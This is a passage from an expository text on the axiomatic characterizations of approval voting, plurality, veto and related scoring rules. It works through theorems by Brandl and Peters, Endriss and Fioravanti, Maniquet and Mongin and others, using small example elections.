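Brandl and Peters derive eight characterizations from the theorem that uses reinforcement, faithfulness and disjoint equality. All eight include reinforcement, and Brandl and Peters give examples to show that none contains an unnecessary axiom. The other conditions concern strategyproofness, agreement with majorities, clones and the removal of inferior candidates.

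Peters states three of the results in a common form. Approval voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and any one of these axioms:

- Strategyproofness: by casting a false ballot, a voter can never add a candidate she approves to the winners or remove one she doesn't approve.
- Cloneproofness: if we add a copy of a candidate, whom voters approve exactly when they approve the original, then the copy wins exactly when the original does, and nobody else's result changes.
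- Independence of losers: deleting a losing candidate doesn't change the winners.

The earlier example shows how such different conditions lead to the same rule. Suppose again that one voter approves A and another approves B and C. By neutrality, the winners are A alone, B and C together, or all three, and each axiom rules out every outcome except the three-way tie.

We first need the result when the second voter approves only B. By anonymity and neutrality, A and B then either both win or both lose. If C were among the winners, adding a voter who approves only C would make C the sole winner. But each candidate would then be the only choice of one voter, so anonymity and neutrality would require a three-way tie. Therefore C loses, and A and B win.

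Under strategyproofness, A can neither beat B and C nor lose to them. If A beat B and C, the second voter could approve only B and produce a tie between A and B, adding a candidate she approves to the winners. If B and C beat A, a voter who really approved only B could add C to her ballot and remove A from the winners.

If only A and B are running and each has one approval, they tie. When we add C as a copy of B, cloneproofness requires that all three win.

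Under independence of losers, A cannot win alone, because deleting C would leave A and B with one vote each, and they would have to tie. If B and C won without A, we could add one voter who approves A and one who approves B. Those two voters by themselves elect A and B, so by reinforcement B would win alone in the merged election. Deleting C would then leave A and B with two votes each, so they would have to tie, but independence of losers would require B to remain the sole winner.

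In all three arguments a ballot changes length. The voter approves more or fewer candidates, adding a clone lengthens the ballot, or removing a candidate shortens it.

Approval voting can also be derived from agreement with majorities. Suppose a rule satisfies reinforcement and continuity, and elects a candidate alone whenever she beats every rival head to head. Let X be one of the candidates with the most approvals. If we take many copies of the electorate and add one voter who approves only X, then X has more approvals than any rival, so she beats each of them head to head and wins alone. By continuity, one extra voter can only break a tie among the original winners, so X was already one of them.

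Now suppose a candidate Z with fewer approvals than X also won. Take two copies of the electorate and add one voter who approves only Z. By reinforcement, Z wins alone. But X still has more approvals than Z, so this contradicts the first step, which showed that the candidates with the most approvals must win.

This argument depends on continuity. If we break approval ties with the splitting rule, the combined rule still satisfies reinforcement and always elects a candidate who beats every rival, if there is one. But when one voter approves A and another approves B and C, it elects A alone.

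### Characterizations without imaginary voters

Proofs that add imaginary voters may not convince a committee with a fixed membership. In 1991, Nicholas Baigent and Yongsheng Xu characterized approval voting for a fixed number of voters, using neutrality, positive responsiveness and independence of symmetric substitutions. Positive responsiveness now applies whenever a winner gains an approval and the ballots are otherwise unchanged. Independence of symmetric substitutions means that the result stays the same if a voter who approves A but not B exchanges those two names with a voter who approves B but not A.

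Suppose A and B have equally many approvals. We can match each voter who approves A but not B with one who approves B but not A. If the voters in each pair trade those two approvals, the result must stay the same, but the trades also amount to swapping the names A and B on every ballot. By neutrality, A and B win or lose together. If A won with fewer approvals than B, we could add approvals for A until the totals were equal. Positive responsiveness would then make A the sole winner, which contradicts the result for equal totals.

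This exchange condition is weaker than Goodin and List's optionwise anonymity, but it also excludes the splitting rule. That rule elects A from the ballots {A} and {B, C}, but B from {B} and {A, C}.

Another theorem by Xu, in Laslier and Sanver's handbook, considers only the ballots that a given set of people actually cast, and compares the results for different groups of those people. It uses faithfulness and three conditions on adding voters:

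- If a new voter approves some of the current winners, exactly those candidates win.
- If she approves none of them, all the current winners still win.
- If a candidate loses in one group and nobody in a second group approves her, she also loses when the groups merge.

These conditions resemble the instructions for keeping a running tally, and a committee could check them by counting its ballots one at a time. Vorsatz, in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, also singles out approval voting without reinforcement, using anonymity, neutrality, strategyproofness and strict monotonicity.

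### Unequal ballots and unequal candidates

Without disjoint equality, rules can give different weights to ballots of different lengths. Nathan studies rules that give each of *k* approved candidates 1/*k*^(1/*p*) points. Setting *p* = 1 gives the splitting rule, *p* = 2 gives a form of quadratic voting, and approval voting is the limit as *p* grows. In one of Nathan's elections, three candidates have 1,522, 1,666 and 1,710 approvals. Approval voting elects the third, *p* = 2 elects the second, and the splitting rule elects the first.

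Nathan adapts the axioms to these rules by changing how many ballots balance one another. For the splitting rule, one voter who approves A balances two who each approve both B and C. So a supporter of the splitting rule also has a disjoint equality axiom, and the dispute is over which version is right. Endriss and Fioravanti characterize the wider family of rules that give less weight to longer ballots.

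If candidates need not be treated equally, a voting rule can weight candidates instead of ballots. In *Weighted Approval Voting*, Massó and Vorsatz (2008) give each candidate a nonnegative weight, fixed in advance. The candidate with the highest product of weight and approvals wins. In the nine-voter election, A, B and C have 4, 2 and 5 approvals. If A has weight 1.5 and the others have weight 1, A wins with a score of 6 to C's 5.

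Alós-Ferrer's axioms exclude this rule, although neutrality is not one of them. Its weights make it violate faithfulness, because a lone voter who approves A and C elects only A. It also violates cancellation and disjoint equality. Massó and Vorsatz therefore require, for each pair of candidates, reinforcement and a strong form of anonymity under which only the two approval totals matter. They also require that removing candidates leave the remaining winners in place, and they add two mild conditions about candidates with and without support.

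Weighted approval voting with positive weights remains strategyproof, so Vorsatz's theorem needs neutrality. But unequal weights violate efficiency. Suppose A has weight 2 and C has weight 1. If three voters approve C and two of them also approve A, then A wins by 4 to 3, even though nobody prefers A to C and one voter prefers C to A. Massó and Vorsatz acknowledge this inefficiency. They have in mind decisions where a group has agreed to favour some options, for example on grounds of seniority.

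### Approval thresholds and a different kind of consistency

Some decisions do not require candidates to compete. A club can admit every applicant whom at least two-thirds of its members support, even if that means admitting nobody. *Approval voting versus proportional threshold methods* (Cato, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) characterizes methods that select every option approved by at least, or by more than, a fixed proportion of voters. In the nine-voter election, a 40% threshold selects A and C, a 50% threshold selects only C, and a 60% threshold selects nobody. Whenever a threshold selects anyone, it selects all the approval winners.

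These methods satisfy an axiom called biconsistency. An option that two separate groups both select must remain selected when the groups merge, and an option that both reject must remain rejected. Approval voting satisfies the first part but fails the second:

| | A | B | C | Approval winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | A |
| District 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Merged | 5 | 8 | 5 | B |

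B loses in both districts but wins overall. This is reasonable in a contest, because B lost to a different rival each time. It would be strange in an admissions committee, where the decision on B should not depend on who else applied.

Threshold methods in turn fail reinforcement. Suppose 10 voters all approve A and B, and another 10 all approve A but only 4 of them approve B. With a 50% threshold, the first group selects both and the second selects only A, so reinforcement would require the combined electorate to select A alone. But B has 14 approvals from the 20 voters, so it is selected too.

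Cato and colleagues characterize the threshold methods by seven axioms, and approval voting satisfies all of them except biconsistency. They characterize approval voting by replacing biconsistency with reinforcement and adding an axiom that voters who approve no options do not affect the result. Such voters do matter under a threshold method, because they lower every option's share.

### Voters with more than two levels of preference

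The main objection to these theorems is that people often have more than two levels of preference. A voter who thinks one candidate excellent, one tolerable and one terrible has to decide whether to approve the middle one, and her preferences don't determine the answer. A review of Brandl and Peters takes this up from Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who favour ballots with more grades. Its example has five voters and two candidates:

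| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| B | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good | Very good |

If voters approve every candidate they find acceptable or better, A wins by 5 approvals to 4. If they approve only candidates they find good or better, B wins by 3 to 2. The reviewer concludes that approval voting gives arbitrary outcomes.

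This is less damaging than it looks when there are only two candidates. Voter 5 prefers B and has nothing to gain from approving A as well. If the three voters with a preference each approve only their favourite, B wins 2 to 1 among them, in agreement with the majority. But then voters are choosing their cutoffs by comparing the candidates instead of reporting whom they find acceptable.

With more candidates, the cutoff can greatly affect who wins. A voter is sincere if, whenever she approves a candidate, she also approves everyone she ranks higher. Peters gives an example with two voters, one ranking A, B, C, D, E and the other B, D, E, A, C. If the first voter approves only A and the second approves B, D, E and A, then A wins alone. If the first approves A and B and the second approves only B, then B wins alone. If the first approves only A and the second approves B and D, then A, B and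 D tie, although both voters prefer B to D.

The theorems remain true as statements about ballots, but their axioms are less compelling for such voters. Faithfulness requires a tie between all the candidates a single voter approves, even if she likes one of them much better. Approval voting still agrees with the majority comparisons on the ballots, but those comparisons may differ from the voters' actual preferences. Strategyproofness also fails once voters have three levels of preference, as Peters notes.

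Steven Brams replies in the preface to Laslier and Sanver's handbook that finer scales have problems of their own. Range voting adds up numerical grades, and majority judgment elects the candidate with the highest median grade. Both can elect a candidate whom only one voter prefers to a rival. Three voters grading from 0 to 5 are enough:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
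| A | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

B wins under both methods, although two of the three voters prefer A. Approval voting can also elect B against the majority's preference. If everyone approves the candidates they grade 1 or higher, B wins by 3 to 2. But the first two ballots then record no preference between A and B, so the result doesn't contradict a majority visible on the ballots, as it does under the other two methods.

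Brams also points out that range voters may have a strategic reason to give their favoured candidates the highest grade and everyone else the lowest. If they all do this, range voting becomes approval voting and the extra grades add no information. This reply is stronger for a contested election than for a small group whose members want to report their opinions honestly. Ceron and Gonzalez avoid assuming dichotomous preferences by deriving the approval ballot from other axioms, but a critic who wants more grades can then reject their condition that no single voter may override the others.

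## Incomplete rankings and the plurality and anti-plurality classes

Plurality and veto use one name from a complete ranking, while approval voting uses a set of candidates. Endriss and Fioravanti study a more general ballot, called a partial order, that works for all three rules. A voter may rank some candidates above others and leave any pair uncompared, perhaps because she is indifferent or doesn't know enough to judge. Her comparisons must be consistent, so if she ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C.

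A complete ranking is a partial order that compares every pair of candidates. An approval ballot ranks every approved candidate above every unapproved one and makes no other comparisons.

### Ballots with several tops and bottoms

A candidate is at the top of a ballot if the voter puts nobody above her, and at the bottom if the voter puts nobody below her. In Endriss and Fioravanti's example, a user ranks six mobile apps. She prefers Instagram to Facebook, Facebook to TikTok, and Gmail to Yahoo, but she cannot compare the first three with the other two, or Uber with anything. Instagram and Gmail are therefore at the top, TikTok and Yahoo are at the bottom, and Uber is at both because she puts nothing above or below it.

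With three candidates there are 19 possible ballots. Six are complete rankings, six approve one or two candidates, and one is blank. The remaining six compare only one pair of candidates, so the third candidate is at both the top and the bottom.

### The two classes

A scoring rule for these ballots may use different points for ballots of different shapes. Two ballots have the same shape if renaming the candidates turns one into the other. Adding a constant to every candidate's score on all ballots of one shape does not change the winners. We can therefore always set the score of one group of candidates on a ballot, such as those outside the top, to 0.

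With that convention, Endriss and Fioravanti generalize plurality in four steps, each narrower than the one before:

- Plurality Class: candidates outside the top get 0 points, no top candidate gets less than 0, and at least one gets more.
- Simple Plurality Class: in addition, all top candidates on the same ballot get the same score.
- Monotonic Simple Plurality Class: in addition, this score depends only on the number of top candidates and never rises as that number grows.
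- Uniform Plurality rule: every top candidate on every ballot gets one point.

Here are the scores for the mobile-app ballot under three members of the Plurality Class:

| App | One point for each top app | One point shared by the top apps | Top apps get a point per app below them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Gmail | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Uber | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Facebook, TikTok, Yahoo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

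The first is the Uniform Plurality rule. The second extends the splitting rule from approval ballots and belongs to the Monotonic Simple Plurality Class. The third is not simple, because it treats the top apps differently. On complete rankings, all three are ordinary plurality, because each voter gives points only to their first-ranked candidate, and every voter gives the same number.

On incomplete ballots they can elect three different candidates. Suppose eight voters cast these ballots:

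| Voters | Ballot | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A above C, B uncompared | A and B | B and C |
| 2 | B above A, C uncompared | B and C | A and C |
| 1 | A, B, C | A | C |
| 2 | C, A, B | C | B |

The totals are:

| Candidate | One point for each top candidate | One point shared | A point per candidate below | Times at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
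| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The Uniform Plurality rule elects B, the splitting rule elects C, and the rule that counts the candidates below elects A.

The generalizations of veto parallel those of plurality. In the Anti-Plurality Class, candidates outside the bottom get 0 points, bottom candidates get 0 or less, and at least one bottom candidate gets less than 0. Rules in the simple subclass give all bottom candidates on a ballot the same penalty. In the monotonic simple subclass, the penalty depends only on the number of bottom candidates and never increases as that number rises. The Uniform Anti-Plurality rule subtracts one point from every bottom candidate, so it elects A in this example.

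### Candidates whom nobody has compared

In the eight-voter election, three of B's five points under the Uniform Plurality rule come from voters who did not compare her with anyone. This becomes a serious problem if a fourth candidate, D, enters and no voter knows enough to compare her with anyone. D would be at the top of all eight ballots and win with 8 points to B's 5. Under the Uniform Anti-Plurality rule, she would be at the bottom of all eight and finish last.

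D still wins when the top candidates on a ballot share the point, because every rule in the Simple Plurality Class gives her the highest score available on each ballot. The rule that scores each candidate by the number of candidates ranked below her gives D no points.

Whether D's victory is absurd depends on why voters left her uncompared. She has a reasonable claim to win if they consider her as good as their favourites, but not if they have never heard of her. A partial order does not distinguish these cases, so anyone who expects many missing comparisons to come from ignorance has a reason to prefer the larger class to its simple subclass.

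### What happens when a voter joins

The two largest classes follow from axioms about adding a voter:

- T-Congruity: if a candidate loses and a new voter does not have her at the top, she still loses.
- B-Congruity: if a candidate wins and a new voter does not have her at the bottom, she still wins.

On approval ballots, T-Congruity is the same as the condition in Xu's running-tally theorem that voters who do not approve a losing candidate cannot make her win. A Borda-style rule that gives each candidate a point for every candidate ranked below her violates T-Congruity, because a candidate in the middle of a ballot can gain points on a rival ranked below her.

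Single-voter axioms now have a strong and a weak form. Faithfulness requires that the winners be exactly a lone voter's top candidates, and partial faithfulness requires only that every winner be one of them. Averseness requires that all of a lone voter's bottom candidates lose, and partial averseness requires only that at least one of them lose. Neither form of averseness applies to the blank ballot, on which every candidate is at the bottom.

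Endriss and Fioravanti prove that a rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity, partial averseness and B-Congruity exactly when it belongs to the Anti-Plurality Class. A version of Young's theorem for incomplete ballots shows that the first four axioms imply such a rule is a scoring rule.

A ballot that ranks A above B and B above C, and leaves D uncompared, has C and D as its bottom. Renaming the four candidates in every possible way gives 24 ballots. If 24 voters each cast a different one, anonymity and neutrality force a four-way tie.

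Now let another voter cast the original ballot. A and B were already winners and neither is at the bottom of her ballot, so by B-Congruity both still win. All the candidates were tied before she voted, so her ballot must give A and B the same score and cannot give C or D a higher one. If she votes alone, partial averseness prevents C and D from both winning, so at least one of them must score less than A and B. These conditions define the Anti-Plurality Class, and the same argument works for every ballot shape.

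Conversely, every rule in the class satisfies B-Congruity. A candidate outside the bottom gets the highest score on the new ballot, so no rival can overtake her.

The corresponding theorem for the Plurality Class replaces partial averseness with partial faithfulness, and B-Congruity with T-Congruity. This time we can remove a voter from the symmetric electorate instead of adding one. Suppose we remove the ballot above, which has A and D at the top. If it gave B more points than some other candidate, B would have a lower total than that candidate among the remaining 23 voters, and would lose. Restoring the ballot produces a four-way tie, so B would become a winner even though the returning voter does not have B at the top. T-Congruity forbids this, so B must have the lowest score on the ballot, and by the same argument so must C.

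Replacing partial faithfulness with full faithfulness narrows the Plurality Class to its simple subclass, because a lone voter's top candidates can all win only if they have equal scores. Full averseness does not do the same for the Anti-Plurality Class, although Endriss and Fioravanti state that it does. Suppose there are three candidates, and a rule follows the Uniform Anti-Plurality rule except on ballots that compare a single pair, where it subtracts two points from the lower candidate in the pair and one from the uncompared candidate. A lone voter who puts A above B then elects only A, as averseness requires, but B and C have different scores. Averseness allows this because it restricts which candidates win under a lone voter's ballot, not how the losers score relative to each other.

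### What happens when a voter changes her ballot

To obtain the monotonic subclasses, Endriss and Fioravanti use axioms about changing one ballot:

- Contraction: if a voter's new top is contained in her old top, every winner who remains in it still wins.
- Expansion: if a voter's new bottom contains her old bottom, every winner who was already in the old one still wins.

A voter who narrows her support should not hurt the candidates she still supports. A voter who rejects more candidates should not hurt those she already rejected. Both axioms also apply when the top or bottom of her ranking stays the same and only her comparisons between candidates change.

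The strong forms protect more winners. Strong Contraction requires every winner to remain a winner unless they left the voter's top, and Strong Expansion requires the same unless they entered her bottom.

Three approval ballots show how much these axioms differ. Suppose one voter approves A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, so by anonymity and neutrality all three candidates win. Let *w*₁ be the number of points an approved candidate gets from a ballot with one name, and *w*₂ the number from a ballot with two. If the first voter drops B and approves only A, the totals become:

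| Candidate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2*w*₂ | *w*₁ + *w*₂ |
| B | 2*w*₂ | *w*₂ |
| C | 2*w*₂ | 2*w*₂ |

Contraction protects A, who remains in the first voter's top, so *w*₁ must be at least as large as *w*₂. Expansion protects C, who was already in that voter's bottom, so *w*₂ must be at least as large as *w*₁. Each strong form protects both A and C, so the two weights must be equal. With three candidates, contraction therefore gives each name on a shorter ballot at least as much weight as each name on a longer one, expansion does the reverse, and either strong form leads to approval voting once a single-voter axiom ensures that approvals count in a candidate's favour.

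All six of Endriss and Fioravanti's main theorems assume anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. The other axioms are as follows:

| Rule or class | Continuity | Single-voter axiom | Axiom about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality Class | Needed | Partial faithfulness | T-Congruity |
| Monotonic Simple Plurality Class | Needed | Faithfulness | Contraction |
| Uniform Plurality rule | Not needed | Partial faithfulness | Strong Contraction |
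| Anti-Plurality Class | Needed | Partial averseness | B-Congruity |
| Monotonic Simple Anti-Plurality Class | Needed | Averseness | Expansion |
| Uniform Anti-Plurality rule | Not needed | Partial averseness | Strong Expansion |

Endriss and Fioravanti regard tops-only as a technical property with no immediate normative appeal, and derive it from Strong Contraction. If a voter rearranges her ballot without changing its top, no candidate leaves the top, so every winner must still win. The same argument applied to the reverse change shows that no new winner appears. Strong Expansion implies bottoms-only in the same way.

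On complete rankings, this derivation gives tops-only no extra support. Each voter has a single top candidate, so the top cannot shrink, and Strong Contraction requires exactly what tops-only requires. The theorem for the Uniform Plurality rule then reduces to Sekiguchi's characterization of plurality, and the one for the Uniform Anti-Plurality rule to Kurihara's characterization of veto. When ballots can have different numbers of top candidates, Strong Contraction also requires that a candidate's support from a voter not depend on how many other candidates the voter ranks at the top.

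### Why the classes need continuity

On complete rankings, plurality and veto can be characterized without continuity. Characterizing the larger classes requires it, because without continuity a rule may break ties by counting something it had not already counted.

Consider a rule that applies the Uniform Plurality rule and then breaks ties in favour of the candidate who is alone at the top of the most ballots. Suppose one voter has only A at the top and another has B and C. Each candidate has one point, and A wins the tie-break. A also wins in *k* copies of this electorate, for any *k*. But if one more voter with B and C at the top joins the *k* copies, B and C win with *k* + 1 points to A's *k*. The rule violates continuity because this one voter changes the result however large *k* is.

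The rule still satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness, T-Congruity and contraction, but it does not belong to the Plurality Class, so continuity is needed to exclude it.

Endriss and Fioravanti use a slightly different tie-break, which keeps every tied candidate who is alone at the top of at least one ballot. Their version gives the same results in this example but violates reinforcement. If one voter has only A at the top and another has only B, both candidates win. In a second electorate, where one voter has only A at the top and another has B and C, A alone wins. Reinforcement requires A alone to win the merged election, but A and B both win, because they have two points each and each is alone at the top of some ballot. Counting the ballots on which each tied candidate is alone at the top removes the problem, because A has two such ballots and B has one.

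On complete rankings this tie-break has no effect. Every ballot has exactly one top candidate, so the second count repeats the first.

Strong Contraction rules out the tie-break even on incomplete ballots. In the earlier example with three approval ballots, the first voter drops B from her top, which leaves A and C with two points each. The tie-break then elects A alone, because one ballot now has only A at the top. Ordinary contraction permits this, but Strong Contraction requires C to remain a winner.

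The same reasoning applies to every composite scoring rule, and these are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. A and C remain tied only if their totals are equal at every stage. Ballots of different sizes must therefore have equal weight at every stage, so a later stage cannot use ballot size to break a tie.

### Where plurality, veto and approval voting meet

On an approval ballot where the voter approves some candidates but not all, every candidate is either at the top or at the bottom, but not both. The Uniform Plurality rule gives approved candidates 1 point and the others 0. The Uniform Anti-Plurality rule gives approved candidates 0 and the others −1. Each candidate's two scores differ by one point on every such ballot, so both rules elect the candidates with the most approvals.

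This also explains where the two uniform rules differ. On a complete ranking of three candidates, plurality treats the middle candidate like the last, and veto treats her like the first. When a ballot puts A above B and leaves C uncompared, the Uniform Plurality rule instead treats C like the higher-ranked A, and the Uniform Anti-Plurality rule treats her like the lower-ranked B. On approval ballots, the two rules agree about every candidate.

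Both theorems for the uniform rules therefore become characterizations of approval voting. Given anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and Strong Contraction, it is enough to assume that a lone voter never elects anyone she does not approve. Even the weaker assumption that at least one of the candidates she does not approve loses is enough.

### Giving long ballots less weight, or more

The larger classes remain distinct on approval ballots. In *Size approval voting*, Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2009) studied the rules that weight each approval by the number of candidates the voter approves, where the weight is never negative and never rises as that number grows. Endriss and Fioravanti also describe the opposite family, anti-size approval rules, which give a candidate more points when the voter approves more candidates.

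With three candidates, these rules form a range. Set the weight of a one-name ballot to 1 and let *r* be the weight of a two-name ballot:

| Value of *r* | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only one-name ballots count, as in plurality |
| 1/2 | Splitting rule |
| 1 | Approval voting |
| Above 1 | Anti-size approval rule |

As *r* grows, one-name ballots matter less and less. In the limit, only two-name ballots count, and each of these rejects one candidate, so the rule is veto. Approval voting is the only rule in both families.

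In the nine-voter election from the first section, four voters approve A, three approve C, and two approve B and C. The totals are 4 for A, 2*r* for B and 3 + 2*r* for C, so the winner depends on the weight *r*. A wins if *r* is below 1/2, A and C tie if it equals 1/2, and C wins if it is above 1/2.

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz characterize size approval voting by anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity, contraction and congruity. Congruity is T-Congruity for approval ballots. Their long proof does not make clear what each axiom contributes. In *Axiomatic analysis of approval-based scoring rules*, Bardal and Endriss show that once the first four axioms imply that the rule is a scoring rule, congruity alone prevents negative weights and contraction alone prevents weights from rising. One can replace congruity with the requirement that a lone voter's approved candidates all win, perhaps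 together with others.

That replacement permits a weight of zero, since a lone voter whose ballot has no effect elects everyone. Endriss and Fioravanti's version of the theorem requires a lone voter's winners to be among those she approves, so every ballot that approves some but not all candidates must have positive weight. Plurality gives zero weight to every ballot that approves more than one candidate. It is a size approval rule for Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, but it does not satisfy Endriss and Fioravanti's axioms on approval ballots.

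Congruity also assumes that naming a candidate on a ballot counts in her favour. Bardal (2023), in *Size Approval Voting Rules*, gives an example where each voter names one of two candidates to reject. If one voter names X, X loses. If two more voters then name Y, X wins, although neither of them named her. This violates congruity, but it is how a veto election should work. The axiom does not fit the ballot's instructions, so the violation is no reason to reject veto.

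Bardal and Endriss use faithfulness and an axiom called splitting to single out the splitting rule. If several voters each approve a different single candidate, the splitting axiom requires that the result stay the same when each of them instead approves all of those candidates. For example, when three voters approve A, B and C respectively, all three candidates tie. If the first two voters both switch to approving A and B, those candidates get 2*w*₂ points each and C gets *w*₁. The three remain tied only if a two-name ballot gives each candidate half the weight that a one-name ballot does, as under the splitting rule.

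Whether shorter ballots deserve more weight depends on what the voters are trying to do. When they are looking for a correct answer, a short ballot may show that a voter knows more. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) gives the example of people who hear a speech and try to identify its language. Someone who approves only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who also approves Persian and Turkish, so giving the shorter ballot more weight is reasonable.

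This reason does not directly apply to an election about preferences. A voter who approves four candidates may know and like them all, and giving her less weight per name penalizes her for being easy to please. A group that wants compromise may prefer to reward her. Bardal considers a poll to schedule a meeting, where a voter who offers more time slots gives each of them more points, and a voter who offers only one slot takes a point away from that slot. If single-slot ballots gave a small positive score instead, the poll would use an anti-size approval rule.

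Such a rule violates contraction. Suppose three people can each attend two of three slots, and each slot suits two of them. If one person withdraws one of her two slots, her remaining slot gets fewer points because her ballot is shorter, and the slot she cannot attend wins. This is a useful incentive when people are just being inflexible, but it is unfair to someone with a real conflict.

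## Adding and removing candidates

Most of the axioms so far compare elections with the same candidates. But candidates also withdraw, parties nominate a second contender, and people with no chance of winning enter the race. Many people think such changes should not affect the contest between the other candidates. Theorists have turned this idea into several conditions that have similar names but differ greatly. Plurality is the standard example of a rule that violates one of them, yet it is the only reasonable rule that satisfies another.

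### Arrow's condition

Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to rules that rank all the candidates. It requires that the collective order of any two candidates depend only on how each voter compares those two. This form of the axiom concerns changes in the ballots while the set of candidates stays the same.

When we rank candidates by their tallies, plurality and veto both fail the requirement that the order of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. In the nine-voter election, four voters rank A, B, C, three rank C, B, A, and two rank B, C, A. Plurality puts A above C, by 4 first places to 3. If the two voters who rank B, C, A switch to C, B, A, then C overtakes A by 5 to 4, although nobody has changed her mind about A and C. With the original rankings, veto puts C above A, because C has 4 last places and A has 5. If the three voters who rank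 C, B, A switch to C, A, B, then A has only 2 last places and overtakes C.

By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship satisfies this condition and respects unanimous preferences when there are three or more candidates and voters may submit any ranking. Approval voting avoids this result when preferences are dichotomous. X's lead over Y in approvals then equals her head-to-head margin (see the section on approval voting), so no other comparison affects their order.

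Independence of losers, a related condition, does involve deleting candidates. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, describes it as the version of Arrow's condition for rules that only choose winners. Plurality fails it in the nine-voter election, where deleting B, who loses, changes the winner from A to C. Veto also fails it. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B wins because nobody ranks her last, but without C, A beats B by 3 to 2.

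Deleting a loser from approval ballots leaves every other candidate's total unchanged, but the result can still change if voters respond by changing their threshold for approval. In the nine-voter election, the first group approves A, the second approves C, and the third approves B and C, so C wins with 5 approvals. If A withdraws and the four voters in the first group don't change their ballots, C beats B by 5 to 2. But all four prefer B to C, and if they now approve B, B wins by 6 to 5.

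Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* points out that approval voting satisfies conditions of this kind only if voters judge each candidate separately, on an absolute scale fixed before the election. Some voters must then mark all the remaining candidates the same even though they prefer some to others, as the four do if they keep their ballots. This is plausible for a club member deciding which applicants are acceptable, but much less so for someone who wants her vote to count in a close race. Plurality and veto do worse, because they fail even when no voter changes her ranking.

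### Approval voting as a way around Arrow's theorem

Maniquet and Mongin (2015), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, use Arrow's condition to characterize approval voting, understood as a method that ranks the candidates by their approvals. They assume dichotomous preferences, at least three candidates and a fixed group of voters, so reinforcement plays no part. Ranking by approvals is the only method that satisfies Arrow's condition, anonymity and two requirements about unanimity:

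- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers X to Y, then X ranks above Y.
- Pareto indifference: if every voter is indifferent between X and Y, then they tie.

An earlier draft, Maniquet and Mongin (2011), *Some Aggregative Theory of Dichotomous Evaluations*, assumed the strong Pareto principle, which combines Pareto indifference with the requirement that X rank above Y whenever at least one voter prefers X and nobody prefers Y. The draft left open whether weak Pareto could replace this requirement, and the published proof shows that it can.

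The proof first shows that the candidates' names don't matter. Suppose we know how X and Y rank and want to get the same result for Z and W. We can change the ballots so that every voter puts Z in the same group as X, and W in the same group as Y. Pareto indifference makes Z tie with X and W tie with Y, so Z and W rank as X and Y do. By Arrow's condition, this holds on any other ballots where the voters compare Z and W the same way.

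Suppose that when one voter prefers X to Y and everyone else is indifferent, X does not rank above Y. Let voter 1 approve only X, let voter 2 approve X and Z, and let the others be indifferent among all three. Only voter 1 distinguishes X from Z, so X does not rank above Z. Only voter 2 distinguishes Z from Y, so Z does not rank above Y. X therefore does not rank above Y, although two voters now prefer X to Y. Repeating this step adds one voter at a time until everyone prefers X to Y, yet X still does not rank above Y. This contradicts weak Pareto, so one voter's preference for X over Y must put X above Y when the others are indifferent. The swap argument from May's theorem completes the proof.

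The splitting rule satisfies every axiom except Arrow's condition. If one voter approves A and another approves B and C, A leads B by 1 to 1/2. If the second voter then drops C, A and B tie, though neither voter has changed how they compare A with B. Pareto indifference is also needed. A method that gives A two extra approvals in an election with nine voters satisfies the other three axioms, but puts A ahead even when every voter is indifferent.

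The possibility disappears if the collective ranking must also be dichotomous, meaning that the group can only sort the candidates into good and bad. Maniquet and Mongin prove that Arrow's condition and weak Pareto then imply dictatorship. The difficulty already appears with two voters, when voter 1 approves A and B and voter 2 approves only A. Both prefer A to C, so A belongs in the upper group and C in the lower. If B joins A, voter 1's preference for B over C prevails, but voter 2's preference for A over B does not. If B joins C, voter 2's preference prevails and voter 1's does not. In each of these comparisons one voter has a preference and the other is indifferent, so the method has to favour one of them. The full proof shows that the favoured voter's preference then prevails on every pair.

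Placing the approval winners in the upper group and everyone else in the lower one doesn't avoid the problem, because it violates Arrow's condition. If one voter approves only A and another approves only C, then A and C are in the upper group and B is in the lower. If the first voter then approves C as well, C wins alone and A drops into the lower group with B, although neither voter has changed how they compare A with B.

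This impossibility is a problem for a panel that must publish a verdict of "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory" on each candidate and wants the verdicts to express its preferences. It is not an objection to electing people by approval voting, because an election separates winners from losers without implying that all the losers are equally bad. Maniquet and Mongin say that the result has no analogue for rules that only choose winners.

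### Deleting dominated candidates

Plurality and veto fail Arrow's condition. A weaker condition, independence of dominated candidates, requires only that deleting a Pareto dominated candidate leave the winners unchanged.

Plurality satisfies this condition because no voter ranks a dominated candidate first, so adding or removing her leaves the other candidates' scores unchanged. Borda violates it. In an example from Goto, two voters prefer X to Y and three prefer Y to X, so Y wins. If X′ enters and every voter ranks her directly below X, the Borda scores become 7 for X and 6 for Y, so X wins instead.

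Veto fails more severely, because one candidate whom everyone ranks last can erase all the differences between the other candidates' scores. In the nine-voter election, B is the only winner, and five voters rank A last. If D joins and everyone ranks her last, she takes all nine last places, and A, B and C tie with none.

Ching (1996), in *A simple characterization of plurality rule*, proves that plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and independence of dominated candidates. As mentioned in the first section, this improves on Richelson's theorem from *A characterization result for the plurality rule* (1978), which also assumed continuity.

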